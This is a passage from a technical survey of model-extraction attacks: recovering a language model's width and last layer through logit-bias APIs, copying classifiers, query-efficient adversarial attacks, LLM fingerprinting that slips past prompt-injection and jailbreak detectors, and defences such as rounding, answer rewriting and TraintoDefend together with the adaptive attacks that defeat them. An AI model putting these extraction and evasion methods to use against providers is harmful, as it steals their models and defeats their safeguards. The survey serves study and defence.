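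The rank can't exceed h, and with more than h varied prompts it almost always equals h. Because of rounding, real answers are never exact combinations of each other, so Carlini and colleagues look for the point where the remaining differences suddenly become tiny. This method gave 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, and the correct value of 8,192 for LLaMA 65B. It gave 757 instead of 768 for GPT-2 Small, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

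The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned all the logits. OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users add a bonus to the logits of tokens they chose. An attacker could add a large bonus to four tokens at a time to push them into the top five, then read their log probabilities and subtract the bonus. Repeating this for the rest of the vocabulary revealed all the logits, up to a constant that didn't affect the attack.

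With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models. They found a width of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, for one and two dollars. They also measured the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for 200 and 800 dollars, but at OpenAI's request did not publish them. OpenAI confirmed that all five results were correct. For a few more dollars, they recovered the entire last layer of ada and babbage, up to a change of coordinates. They saw no obvious way to recover the layer before it.

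OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The method of Ellis and colleagues works through more restrictive interfaces, but it would typically cost much more, at over a million dollars per model.

The width is a model attribute, like those kennen predicts, but the attacker computes it from the victim alone, without needing a list of possible values or an accuracy rate estimated on other models. However, the method measures only what the interface returns, so a provider could make a model look wider than it is by adding artificial dimensions to the last layer. The width alone doesn't determine a model's total size, which also depends on the number of layers.

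### Training a student to match the weights

In another approach, as in functional copying, the attacker trains a "student" network on the answers of the victim, the "teacher". The attacker continues training until the student's weights, not just its answers, match the teacher's.

Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024), in *Sequencing the Neurome*, use a student with exactly the same architecture as the victim. They train several students at once and create queries on which the students disagree most, since those answers rule out the most candidates. With 5.5 million queries, they recovered a network with 1.6 million weights, and no weight was off by more than about 0.0001. Their deepest network had five hidden layers. (They describe it as seven layers deep, which includes the input and output.)

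On a digit network with about 100,000 weights, the student approach needed 825,000 queries. The 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues needed about 3 million on a nearly identical network, but it was far more precise, partly because it used 64-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. The student approach isn't limited to ReLU, and it worked for all six optimisers that Goldfeder and colleagues used to train the victim networks.

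The method isn't guaranteed to work, though. Training worked best when each layer was somewhat narrower than the one before. It sometimes failed when the layers narrowed too quickly or too slowly, and it had particular difficulty with networks that narrow and then widen again. The method also assumes that the victim's weights started from a standard random distribution, which is true of many networks, but an outsider can't check it.

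A student can also imitate the answers almost perfectly and still have the wrong weights. In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons by querying it with the 60,000 MNIST images it was trained on. The recovery failed. The students' average squared error was about 0.0001 on those images but about 5 on pictures of clothing. The network had 407,000 weights, and the answers to 60,000 similar images were apparently too few to determine them.

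Adding ordinary random noise to the images didn't help. Beiser and colleagues suspect that the increases and decreases across the 784 pixels mostly cancel out, so a neuron's input barely changes and its outputs reveal little about its weights. They therefore made one copy of each image with noise that only brightened the pixels and another with noise that only darkened them. With the resulting 180,000 queries, they recovered the weights of every neuron almost exactly.

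Beiser and colleagues used students with four times as many neurons as the victim, which makes training more likely to succeed. Several student neurons then end up as copies of the same victim neuron, and a clustering step merges them. In principle, the attacker therefore doesn't need to know the victim's exact width. However, the researchers set the students' width based on the victim's, and they studied only networks with a single hidden layer.

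### Comparing prediction with recovery

The table compares predicting attributes with a metamodel and recovering weights from a ReLU network's bends.

| | Predicting attributes | Recovering weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must know | The task, the possible values of each attribute, and what kind of data the victim learned from | The architecture, and that the network uses ReLU |
| Reference models | 5,000 in kennen's main experiment | None |
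| Queries | 100 images for kennen | 3 million with raw outputs (2020); 5 to 106 billion with hard labels (2026) |
| Output | A probability for each listed value | The weights, up to order and scale |
| Guarantee | None for an individual victim | Exact in theory, if arithmetic is precise and every relevant neuron switches |
| Scale | From digit classifiers to ImageNet networks | About 100,000 weights with raw outputs (2020); 14,000 in the complete hard-label attack (2026) |
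| Typical failure | A confident wrong answer when the victim differs from the reference models | Missing or wrong neurons when bends are rare or rounding hides them |

An attacker is also more likely to notice when weight recovery has failed, because they can send the victim model new queries and compare its outputs with those of the recovered network. There is no such test for a metamodel's prediction that a network used dropout, and DREAM's low accuracy on unfamiliar data shows that such predictions need checking.

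The two methods are not simply rivals, mainly because weight recovery usually assumes that the architecture is known, and the architecture is part of what attribute inference tries to find (first row of the table). Goldfeder and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that many companies publish their architectures and keep only the weights secret. But companies don't do this for all of the most valuable models. Carlini and colleagues point out that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's architecture or size.

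Kennen's predictions are too coarse to fill this gap. A recovery attack normally needs the number of neurons in every layer, while kennen-io predicts only the number of layers and one of eight ranges for the total number of weights, and it gets the range right less than half the time. Its prediction of the activation function is more accurate and would be more useful. If it predicted tanh, an attacker would know that looking for bends would probably waste queries.

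A metamodel could also shorten the list of architectures for extract-and-test. Ito and colleagues' attack uses nearly all its queries to collect bends before it starts recovering the first layer, so an attacker could probably reuse those bends for every architecture on the list. None of these papers combines a metamodel with extract-and-test. The combination may be unnecessary for convolutional ReLU networks, because Liu and colleagues' method computes the architecture directly.

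Even perfect recovery of a network's weights doesn't directly reveal its training settings. Goldfeder and colleagues could recover weights without knowing which optimiser had produced them, but they still didn't know the optimiser afterwards. An attacker with every weight would need another method to identify it, such as a metamodel trained on networks whose optimisers are known.

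## Copying behaviour, and what knowing the architecture adds

Functional copying requires neither the victim's weights nor its optimiser. The attacker collects inputs x_1 to x_n, sends them to the victim f, and trains a surrogate g on the answers:

min_θ Σ_i L( g_θ(x_i), f(x_i) )

Here θ is the surrogate's weights and L is a measure of error, such as cross-entropy loss. This is ordinary supervised training, except that the victim supplies the labels. The victim appears in the formula only through its answers, so the attacker can give the surrogate any architecture that accepts the same inputs and returns the same kind of output. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) looked at 44 papers on copying image classifiers and found that most of them tested surrogates with a different architecture from the victim's.

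### Accuracy and fidelity

A surrogate's accuracy is the share of test inputs it classifies correctly. Its fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong.

One of the experiments in *Attackers Can Do Better* shows how far apart the two can be. The victim was a ResNet-34 that classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The surrogate was another ResNet-34, trained on the victim's hard labels for 45,000 photographs. The published percentages give these counts for the 10,000 test photographs:

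| Outcome | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Both models are right | 9,215 |
| Only the surrogate is right | 452 |
| Only the victim is right | 146 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 135 |
| Both are wrong, with different answers | 52 |

The surrogate's accuracy is 96.7%, higher than the victim's 93.6%. This is possible because the surrogate started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, while the victim was trained from scratch. The surrogate's fidelity to the victim is 93.5%. It reproduced 98% of the victim's correct answers but only 21% of the victim's mistakes.

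A victim model's mistakes are hard to copy, so a surrogate's fidelity tends to stay below the victim's accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues describe that accuracy as a limit on fidelity, but one of their surrogates slightly exceeded it, with 91.95% fidelity to a victim that was 91.76% accurate.

A competitor who wants to sell a cheaper service mainly needs accuracy, while someone studying the victim's weaknesses needs fidelity, and the best surrogate can differ between the two. In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025), which covers models of networks such as citation links, a design called GPS reproduced the victim's decisions best, but compact surrogates often matched its accuracy with far fewer parameters. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues reviewed 47 papers in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) and recommend reporting both measures,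 because many papers leave out fidelity.

Fidelity is also only an average. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) found that surrogates with high fidelity could differ from the victim on particular inputs, and that fairness between groups of people could vary among models close to the surrogate. If the victim is a decision tree, ordinary test data may never reach some of its branches. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit a model's explanations of its answers, cites work that also measures fidelity on inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space.

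### Does the surrogate need the victim's architecture?

Even if copying works with any reasonable architecture, inferring the victim's can make the copy more accurate. Li and colleagues tested this using DREAM, the inference method they developed, and MAZE, a copying attack in which a neural network generates the query images. The victim was a digit classifier with 86.4% accuracy. The copy reached 68.5% with the victim's own architecture, 62.8% with the one DREAM inferred, and 45.9% with a random one.

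The inferred architecture therefore gave three quarters of the benefit of knowing the true one. Li and colleagues say this is because a surrogate with a similar structure is more likely to capture the same patterns.

The result is hard to rely on, though. It comes from a single dataset (MNIST), and Li and colleagues report one figure for each case without saying how much it varies between runs. Data-free attacks like MAZE can also be unstable. In the attack that Nguyen and colleagues set out to improve, accuracy fluctuated by 23 points, about as much as the gap between the random architecture and the true one.

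The gain is also surprisingly large. In the main tests on MNIST victims, DREAM got about four of seven architecture attributes right on average, compared with about three for guessing. If this victim was typical, one more correct attribute raised accuracy by 17 points. Perhaps one attribute, such as batch normalisation, matters far more than the others, or perhaps the random architecture was an unlucky choice.

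*MISLEADER* (2025) provides some independent support. It reports another data-free attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers of three architectures, using surrogates of three architectures. The surrogates were clearly more accurate when their architecture matched the victim's. These victims were defended against copying, so the pattern may differ for undefended classifiers.

*Attackers Can Do Better* reached the opposite conclusion. Oliynyk and colleagues trained 180 surrogates against each of three CIFAR-10 victims, using only hard labels. The table shows the fidelity of some of these surrogates to two of the victims, both trained from scratch. The queries were photographs from CIFAR-10.

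| Surrogate | SimpleNet victim, 1,000 queries | SimpleNet victim, 45,000 queries | ResNet-34 victim, 1,000 queries | ResNet-34 victim, 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 50.4 | 90.6 | 51.0 | 91.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 81.3 | 91.7 | 82.5 | 93.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 80.0 | 92.0 | 78.7 | 93.5 |

For the SimpleNet victim, a surrogate with the same architecture did worst. However, the SimpleNet surrogates started from scratch and the ResNet surrogates started from ImageNet weights, so the table mixes the effect of architecture with that of earlier training. The comparison between the two ResNets is cleaner: against the ResNet-34 victim, the smaller ResNet-18 surrogate did better than the ResNet-34 surrogate with 1,000 queries and practically as well with 45,000. But the two architectures are similar, so this doesn't show that a completely different one would do as well.

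Oliynyk and colleagues advise attackers to choose an architecture that suits the amount and difficulty of their own data, rather than one that matches the victim's. In their experiments, the data mattered more than the architecture. A ResNet-18 surrogate of the ResNet-34 victim, trained with 45,000 queries, had a fidelity of 93.4% using CIFAR-10 photographs, 89.6% using photographs from a similar collection, and 77.3% using pictures from an image generator.

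Whether the victim started from pretrained weights did seem to matter. With generated pictures, a SimpleNet surrogate reached 68% fidelity for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, but only 51% for a ResNet-34 that had started from ImageNet weights. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the attacker should train the surrogate the way the owner trained the victim. Their experiments don't quite establish this, because none of them trained the same surrogate architecture both from scratch and from ImageNet weights. The ResNet surrogates, which started from ImageNet weights, also had the highest fidelity for the victims trained from scratch.

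These findings may not conflict. Both studies that found a large benefit from matching used attacks that train an image generator as they run. The surrogate guides which images the generator produces, so a poorly suited surrogate may also lead to poor queries. An attacker with real photographs or a ready-made image generator doesn't have this problem. The studies also differ in their datasets, victims and outputs, and *SoK* declines to rank extraction methods across papers because such comparisons often change several factors at once. An experiment that varied only the architecture, with and without real photographs, would show whether the generator explains the difference.

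### Fooling a classifier through its relatives

Attackers also use other networks to prepare adversarial examples, and here the architecture has a clearer effect. Oh and colleagues tested this with the 19 ImageNet networks whose families kennen had learned to identify. They made almost invisible changes to 100 photographs so that some of the networks would misclassify them, then ran the altered photographs through a network they had held out.

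The table shows how often the held-out network misclassified the altered photographs. The last row uses one network from each of the five families.

| Altered to fool | SqueezeNet | VGG | VGG with batch normalisation | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original photographs) | 38 | 32 | 28 | 30 | 29 |
| SqueezeNet | 64 | 49 | 45 | 39 | 35 |
| VGG | 62 | 96 | 96 | 57 | 52 |
| VGG with batch normalisation | 50 | 85 | 95 | 47 | 44 |
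| ResNet | 64 | 72 | 78 | 87 | 77 |
| DenseNet | 58 | 63 | 70 | 76 | 90 |
| One network per family | 70 | 93 | 93 | 75 | 80 |

Alterations usually work best within a family, probably because the attacker computes them from gradients, and networks built from the same kinds of layers tend to have similar gradients. The table fits this explanation. The two VGG families differ only in batch normalisation, and alterations made for one work well on the other. ResNets and DenseNets both have shortcuts that carry the output of early layers past later ones, and they are more vulnerable to each other's alterations than to those made for VGG or SqueezeNet. The networks within a family may also have similar gradients because the same people trained them in the same way.

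Oh and colleagues then compared attackers with different knowledge of the victim:

| What the attacker knows | Misclassified photographs (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so they target several families | 82.2 |
| The family kennen predicted | 85.7 |
| The true family | 86.2 |
| The exact network and its weights | 100.0 |

Kennen's prediction gave nearly all of the benefit of knowing the family, but that benefit was only 4 points. With just 100 photographs, chance could account for part of it. Full access added almost 14 more points.

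The effect of knowing the family varied widely around the average. Compared with a general attack on all five families, targeting the right one raised the error rate by 12 percentage points for ResNets and 10 for DenseNets, but by only 2 or 3 for the two VGG families, where the general attack already succeeded more than 90% of the time. For SqueezeNet it lowered the error rate by 6 points, probably because the attacker had only one other SqueezeNet. Knowing the family seems to help only when the attacker has several good examples of it and the general attack leaves room for improvement.

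### Learning to estimate gradients

An attacker can also do without a similar network and estimate the victim's gradient through queries. They raise one pixel value slightly, then lower it, and compare the victim's scores:

∂ℓ/∂x_i ≈ [ ℓ(x + h e_i) − ℓ(x − h e_i) ] / 2h

Here ℓ is the quantity the attacker wants to change, h is a small number, and e_i selects the pixel value x_i. If ℓ is 0.52 after adding 0.01 to the pixel value and 0.50 after subtracting 0.01, the estimated slope is 0.02 / 0.02 = 1. Each estimate takes two queries per pixel value, or more than 20,000 for one small colour photograph from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

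*Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reduces the number of queries needed by using fast-adaptation meta-learning, like that of Finn and colleagues. Its network A, the meta attacker, takes an image and predicts the victim's gradient with respect to every pixel value. Network A is trained on networks whose weights the attacker has, so the true gradients are available, with each network as one task.

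In the inner step, a copy of A with weights θ learns to predict the gradients G_i of known network i on a few images X:

θ_i′ = θ − α∇‖A_θ(X) − G_i‖²

The outer step moves the shared starting weights part of the way towards the average of the adapted copies:

θ ← θ + ε · (1/n) Σ_i (θ_i′ − θ)

Suppose A had only one weight, with a value of 1, and two tasks moved it to 1.4 and 2.0. The average change is 0.7, so with ε = 0.5 the new starting weight is 1.35. This rule is called Reptile. Unlike the method of Finn and colleagues, it doesn't measure the error on fresh data after the inner step.

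During an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the attacker queries the classifier to estimate the gradient only in every fifth round, and only for the 500 pixel values where the previous gradient was largest. They fine-tune A on these estimates. In the other four rounds, A predicts the gradient without queries.

On a ResNet-18 that did not closely resemble any of the practice networks, Meta Attack needed an average of 1,583 queries per photograph. AutoZoom, an earlier method, needed 3,112, and Zoo, which estimates gradients one pixel value at a time, needed 8,192. But Meta Attack succeeded on only 94% of the photographs, while the other two succeeded on all of them. The trade-off was sharper when the attacker also chose which wrong answer the victim should give. For one Tiny-ImageNet victim, Meta Attack needed 11,498 queries and AutoZoom needed 53,778, but Meta Attack succeeded only 54% of the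 time, compared with 87% for AutoZoom.

Only part of the saving comes from meta-learning. Du and colleagues compared the trained meta attacker with one that started from random weights and learned only during the attack, and the trained version needed about 30% fewer queries. The rest of the saving comes from estimating fewer pixel values in fewer rounds. Training on several networks seems to be important. In a test on MNIST, the meta-trained version needed 1,103 queries, the untrained one 1,721, and a version trained on the gradients of a single network 1,899.

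### A surrogate prepared for any victim

The Simulator, introduced in *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, predicts the victim's logits instead of its gradients. It is therefore a surrogate model in the usual sense, but most of its training happens before the attacker queries the victim.

To train the Simulator, Ma, Chen and Yong ran an existing attack called Bandits against known networks, 14 of them for CIFAR-10, and recorded the queries and answers. Bandits sends queries in pairs, and each training task contains 100 pairs from an attack on one network. In the inner step, the Simulator trains on the first 50 pairs for 12 rounds. In the outer step, it predicts the answers to the other 50, and its starting weights are adjusted to reduce the prediction error, averaged over 30 tasks. This closely follows the method of Finn and colleagues. It also matches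 how the Simulator is used in an attack, where it has to learn from the first answers and predict the later ones.

The attacker sends the first ten pairs of queries to a new victim and fine-tunes the Simulator on the answers. After that, only every fifth pair goes to the victim, and the Simulator answers the rest.

The abstract claims a reduction in queries of "several orders of magnitude", but the results section reports at most a factor of about two compared with Bandits. On CIFAR-10, for example, the average fell from 107 queries to 48 for one victim and from 151 to 92 for another, PyramidNet-272. A rival method that uses one ordinary, fixed surrogate needed only 64 for PyramidNet-272.

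Meta-learning again accounts for a small part of the gain. For PyramidNet-272, a simulator trained on the same data without meta-learning needed 102 queries, and one with no prior training needed 105. The untrained simulator therefore accounts for 46 of the 59 queries saved. Meta-learning helped more on the hardest photographs, where it lowered the maximum from 1,374 queries to 834.

Ma, Chen and Yong also ran Meta Attack and got much worse results than Du and colleagues. Meta Attack needed 2,359 queries for PyramidNet-272, far more than Bandits, whereas Du and colleagues had found that Bandits needed almost three times as many queries as Meta Attack. The two studies attacked different models and set different tasks. In this type of test, Ma, Chen and Yong allowed changes of up to 4.6 (the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values), while the successful changes in Du and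 colleagues' CIFAR-10 test averaged about 0.3. A method for finding very small changes has little advantage when much larger ones are allowed. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, says that Meta Attack significantly reduces the number of queries mainly when the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance.

Neither method reveals how the victim was built, because the practice tasks have no labels such as "uses ReLU". The Simulator is a ResNet-34 whatever the victim's architecture. It adapts to each victim without the step Oh and colleagues had suggested, which was to use a metamodel to choose a surrogate's architecture.

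## Defences against attribute inference and weight recovery

Most of the attacks so far were on undefended models. An owner could defend a model by returning less detailed answers, altering the answers before sending them, or training the model differently. Such defences often stop the attack they target, but an adaptive attack is a harder test because the attacker knows how the defence works and changes the method to get around it.

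### Less detailed scores

Returning only the winning class, or hard label, protects a model much better against some attacks than others. It reduces kennen-o's accuracy to less than five points above guessing, but kennen-i's crafted images still reveal some attributes. Attackers have recovered weights from hard labels alone, which several early papers treated as a complete defence, although they needed billions of queries. Hard labels do little to prevent copying, since the successful CIFAR-10 surrogates were trained on nothing else.

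Withholding confidence scores also hurts honest users, many of whom need to know how sure a classifier is. A clinic, for example, might send a scan to a radiologist whenever the top class gets a probability below 90%. Returning a list of the top few classes is a weak compromise, since kennen-o's accuracy jumps as soon as the interface reveals the second most likely digit.

An attacker can still estimate a model's weights from rounded scores. The logistic regression in the earlier example has weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. If the service rounds its three probabilities to 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the attacker computes weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49, which is close enough for most purposes. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to two or three decimals weakened their equation-solving attack, but it still did far better than an attack that saw only labels. Rounding was a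 better defence for decision trees that output class probabilities, because the attacker recognised each branch by its exact probabilities, and several branches could look the same after rounding.

Oh and colleagues did not test kennen on rounded scores. Rounding might work well against it, because a good digit classifier often gives the right digit a probability above 99%. With two decimals, most of the other nine digits would get 0.00, and kennen-o would lose their ranking, which it relies on heavily.

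### Rounding and an attack that adapts to it

Rounding looks like a good way to stop attacks that search for bends in a ReLU network, because these attacks measure tiny differences between outputs. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a student project at MIT in spring 2026, tested it against the 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov. Their service returns

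f_r(x) = round( f(x) · 2^(N−1) ) / 2^(N−1)

where f(x) is the true output and N is the number of bits. With N = 32, the outputs change by about one part in ten billion, which no honest user would notice. Even so, the original attack failed every time.

Noman and colleagues then adapted the attack, which originally compared outputs at points extremely close together. The adapted attack widens the gap until the output crosses about 64 rounding steps, and checks that there is no bend between the two points. The wider gap makes the slope estimate less sensitive to rounding. Suppose the true slope is 3 and the service rounds to the nearest 0.01. Between two points 0.002 apart, the true output changes by 0.006, so the rounded outputs differ by 0 or 0.01, and the estimated slope is 0 or 5. Between two points 0.2 apart, the true output changes by 0.6. Rounding can shift this change by at most 0.01,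 so the estimate lies between 2.95 and 3.05.

Coarser rounding requires wider gaps, and eventually almost every gap wide enough also contains a bend. The table shows the number of successful trials on small networks. A dash means the study gives no figure.

| Bits (N) | Average change to the output | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | – | 8 of 9 | – |
| 32 | 0.00000001% | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
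| 18 | – | – | 5 of 6 |
| 16 | 0.0005% | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 0.1% | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

In the last column, recovery counts as a success if the recovered network's average error is less than half the average size of the victim's output. This is a lenient threshold, and at 32 bits the best recovered networks had errors of only about 0.01%.

It is unclear which level of rounding is safe. Noman and colleagues recommend at most 18 bits in their abstract and at most 16 in the body, and describe 8 bits as safe. But in a preliminary test on one network with two hidden layers, the adapted attack reached an error of about 11% even at 8 bits. This was a single run, and none of the networks tested had more than about 3,300 weights.

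If the service adds random noise instead of rounding its outputs, an attacker can reduce the noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers. Quadrupling the repetitions halves the remaining error. Storing the weights with fewer bits doesn't help much either. The original attack worked almost perfectly on networks with 16-bit weights, because a network with less precise weights still has exact slopes and sharp bends as long as the service computes its outputs in full precision.

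### Hiding a language model's logits

The attack that computes a language model's width needs exact logits for thousands of tokens, so a provider can block it by withholding numbers. How much this affects users depends on which numbers are withheld. Carlini and colleagues point out that developers have legitimate uses for the option to raise or lower a token's logit, such as forcing answers into a fixed format. They suggest replacing this option with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of these uses.

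Partial defences mostly increase the number of queries an attacker needs. If a provider hides the log probabilities but lets users adjust logits, the attacker can still find each logit by trial and error. Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 5 and another has a logit of 2. At temperature zero, the second token appears only when its bonus exceeds 3. The attacker tries a bonus of 4 and sees the token, tries 2 and doesn't, and keeps halving the interval. By testing many tokens at once, Carlini and colleagues needed an average of only 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when they could see five log probabilities.

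Even a very restrictive interface can reveal logits. Suppose users see only the top token's probability and can change a token's logit only by lowering it by 1. The top token has a probability of 60% and another token has 10%. Lowering the second token's logit shrinks its weight from 10 to 3.7 and the total from 100 to 93.7, so the top token's probability rises to 60 / 93.7, or 64.0%. If the second token had only 1%, the top token would rise to just 60.4%. The size of the rise therefore reveals the hidden probability, though less precisely for rare tokens because their effect is tiny.

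Carlini and colleagues also consider limiting how many adjusted queries a user may send for each prompt. The limit must not depend on the model's true width, or it would reveal that width. An attacker could also get around the limit by spreading the queries over many accounts. Splitting the last layer in two, with a nonlinear step in between, would stop the attack but take a lot of computation. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the new last layer would need more than 10 billion weights. Running the model at lower precision doesn't help, as the attack found the same width for Llama-7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

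A provider could instead mislead the attacker. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding columns to its last layer and feeding them random noise. The noise was strong enough to look real but too weak to affect the text much.

None of this prevents inference from text. LLMmap, Bruckner's one-word questions and the two methods for estimating size all work without logits, and a provider can't withhold the text that customers pay for. An attacker can also estimate token probabilities by repeating a prompt many times, but not precisely enough to compute the model's width. Measuring a 10% probability to within about 0.1 percentage points takes some 90,000 samples, and the attacker would need much greater precision for thousands of tokens, most of them far rarer.

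### Rewriting the answers

If the wording of a model's answers reveals which model wrote them, the provider can change the wording. In *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025) passed every answer through a second language model, the filter, with instructions to reword anything that might identify the first. They used nine open models, each with at most 10.7 billion parameters. For each LLMmap test, they picked the filter at random from the eight models not being tested.

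Without the filter, LLMmap identified eight of the models in all 20 attempts and the ninth in 18. The most effective of seven sets of filter instructions reduced average accuracy to 24.4%, with a range of 5% to 45% for individual models. The least effective set reduced average accuracy to 47.4%. LLMmap identified the filter instead of the original model in about 17% of attempts.

Kurian and colleagues measured the loss of quality by comparing embeddings of the original and rewritten answers. The average similarity was 0.956, where 1 means identical. This is a weak test of quality, since a wrong date or a missing "not" may barely change an embedding. One set of instructions even had the filter replace identifying details with "plausible, misleading alternatives". Users also lose the exact wording, which matters for quotations and code, and the provider has to run two models for every answer.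 Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, note that rephrasing without a loss of quality takes a second model as good as the first.

The defence has not been tested against an attacker who prepares for it. LLMmap had never trained on filtered answers, and an attacker could easily filter the reference models' answers too. Kurian and colleagues point out that repeated tests may reveal a pattern. If LLMmap is right 24% of the time and its errors spread evenly over eight other models, then after 50 attempts the right model would have about 12 votes and the others about 5 each. Counting votes wouldn't work for a model that LLMmap identifies only 5% of the time.

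The same paper also improves the attack. Kurian and colleagues had a language model write 50 questions, then used reinforcement learning to select from them one at a time, with a reward for high accuracy with few questions. The resulting three questions identified the right model in 169 of 180 tests (93.89%), compared with 148 (82.22%) for three random questions from the same list. SmolLM2 alone accounts for 8 of the 21 additional successes. The test was easier than LLMmap's original one because it varied only the sampling settings, not the system prompts. Against these three questions, the filter caused 5 to 15 errors in 20 attempts per model, so the attack still succeeded at least a quarter of the time.

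A provider can also refuse suspicious questions. Li and colleagues tested common safety filters and found that a detector for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) flagged three of LLMmap's eight questions, while a detector for attempts to bypass safety training flagged four. Neither flagged any of AdaptPrint's 48 questions. A filter for off-topic queries caught more of LLMmap's questions, but a general-purpose assistant can't use one because it has to accept questions on any topic.

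Rewriting also doesn't stop someone from identifying the model by watching a customer's encrypted connection, which doesn't require seeing the words. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports 93.2% accuracy in identifying models from such traffic. Rewording the prompts lowered this to 69.5%. Providers can disguise the size and timing of data packets by padding them or sending tokens in groups, but this uses more bandwidth or delays the answer.

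### Masking the machine

A provider can change a model's style, but the traces of its software and hardware are harder to remove because they come from rounding errors. Eliminating the differences between systems would require every engine and GPU to add numbers in the same order and round them the same way. Researchers have proposed this, but Wimbauer and colleagues consider it unrealistic for large services, which use varied hardware and software to meet different budgets and speed requirements.

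The alternative is to hide the differences in noise. If one system always answers "No" to the question about the 1966 World Cup and another always answers "Yes", the noise must be strong enough to make both systems' answers vary. Users then get different answers to the same question. Wimbauer and colleagues think most everyday applications could tolerate this, but not medical or safety-critical ones. It would also cause problems for programs that rely on a model to produce the same code or data format every time.

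Noise does not fully protect the system either. Ordinary random sampling already adds a lot of noise, and the attack still identified the engine in most cases. An attacker who doesn't know the temperature can estimate it by repeating a prompt and measuring how much the answers vary. An unusual system prompt gives little protection if the attacker can extract it, since the attack was then about 99.7% accurate at temperature zero.

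Wimbauer and colleagues recommend limiting the number and length of prompts as the easiest defence, but note that attackers can get around this by using several accounts. They did not test this or any of their other proposals. A limit would help most when the model samples its answers randomly, because an attack can then take more than 5,000 queries. At temperature zero, the attack needs so few prompts that no usable limit would stop it.

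### Making neurons look alike

TraintoDefend changes the network instead of its answers. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as the first defence designed specifically against weight recovery from a network's bends. (This is Ashley Kurian, not the Kevin Kurian of the rewriting study.) It trains a network to minimise

L_task + λ Σ_(i,j) ‖w_i − w_j‖²

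where L_task is the usual training error, w_i and w_j are the incoming weights of two neurons in the same layer, and λ sets how strongly training pushes them together. For neurons with weights (2, −1) and (1.9, −0.8), the sum is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05.

The defence aims to make similar neurons switch on together, so that an attacker can't separate their effects. The neuron in the earlier example has weights of 2 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 3, so switching it on changes the output's slopes by 6 and −3. Suppose a second neuron has weights of 2 and −0.8 and an outgoing weight of 5. If both switch on within the same small step, the slopes change by 16 and −7, a ratio that matches neither neuron's weights.

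The defence works only if the neurons are similar but not identical. Kurian and Aysu explain it with two identical neurons, but it fails in that case. If both neurons had weights of 2 and −1, the slopes would change by 16 and −8. These changes are in the same ratio as the weights, and a single neuron with an outgoing weight of 8 could replace both.

Kurian and Aysu tested the defence on 13 small networks, all with 784 inputs. An existing attack recovered the unprotected versions in 14 minutes to 4 hours, but had not recovered the protected ones after 48 hours. The defence changed the accuracy of the networks trained on MNIST by less than one percentage point, and sometimes improved it. It adds no computation when the network answers queries. They argued that protecting the first layer is enough, because the attack recovers one layer at a time.

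Kurian and Aysu also calculated the chance that a random input falls in the region where two neurons are in different states. For the least similar pair in one network, it dropped from 74% to 0.17%. They treated this as the attacker's chance of success, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and instead searches for the boundaries where neurons switch, however close together they are. They acknowledged that the defence "does not improve the theoretical security" and only makes the attack harder in practice.

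### How SimBreak got around it

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, examined six of the protected MNIST networks to find out which stage of the attack had failed. They first checked whether neurons switch together. Near the bends the attack had found, steps of about 0.00003 or less never switched two first-layer neurons at once. Steps of 0.0001 did so 15 times in about 300,000 attempts in one network and never in the other five. Two neurons with similar weights have nearly parallel boundaries, but there is usually a gap between the boundaries, so a small enough step crosses only one.

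The attack's measurements were therefore sound, and it failed only when it sorted them. Each measurement has an unknown scale, so the original rule compares ratios between weights to decide which bends belong to the same neuron. With 784 inputs, it treats two measurements as a match if about ten of the ratios agree, no matter how much the rest differ. This caused no errors in ordinary networks, but in protected ones different neurons often agreed on that many ratios, and a single false match is enough to merge two groups. In the four networks where Wu and colleagues examined the groups, every first-layer neuron was involved in false matches.

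SimBreak, their replacement rule, compares all the weights at once. For two measurements p and q, it finds the scale that fits best and measures what is left over:

s = (p · q) / ‖q‖², D = ‖p − s q‖ / ‖p‖

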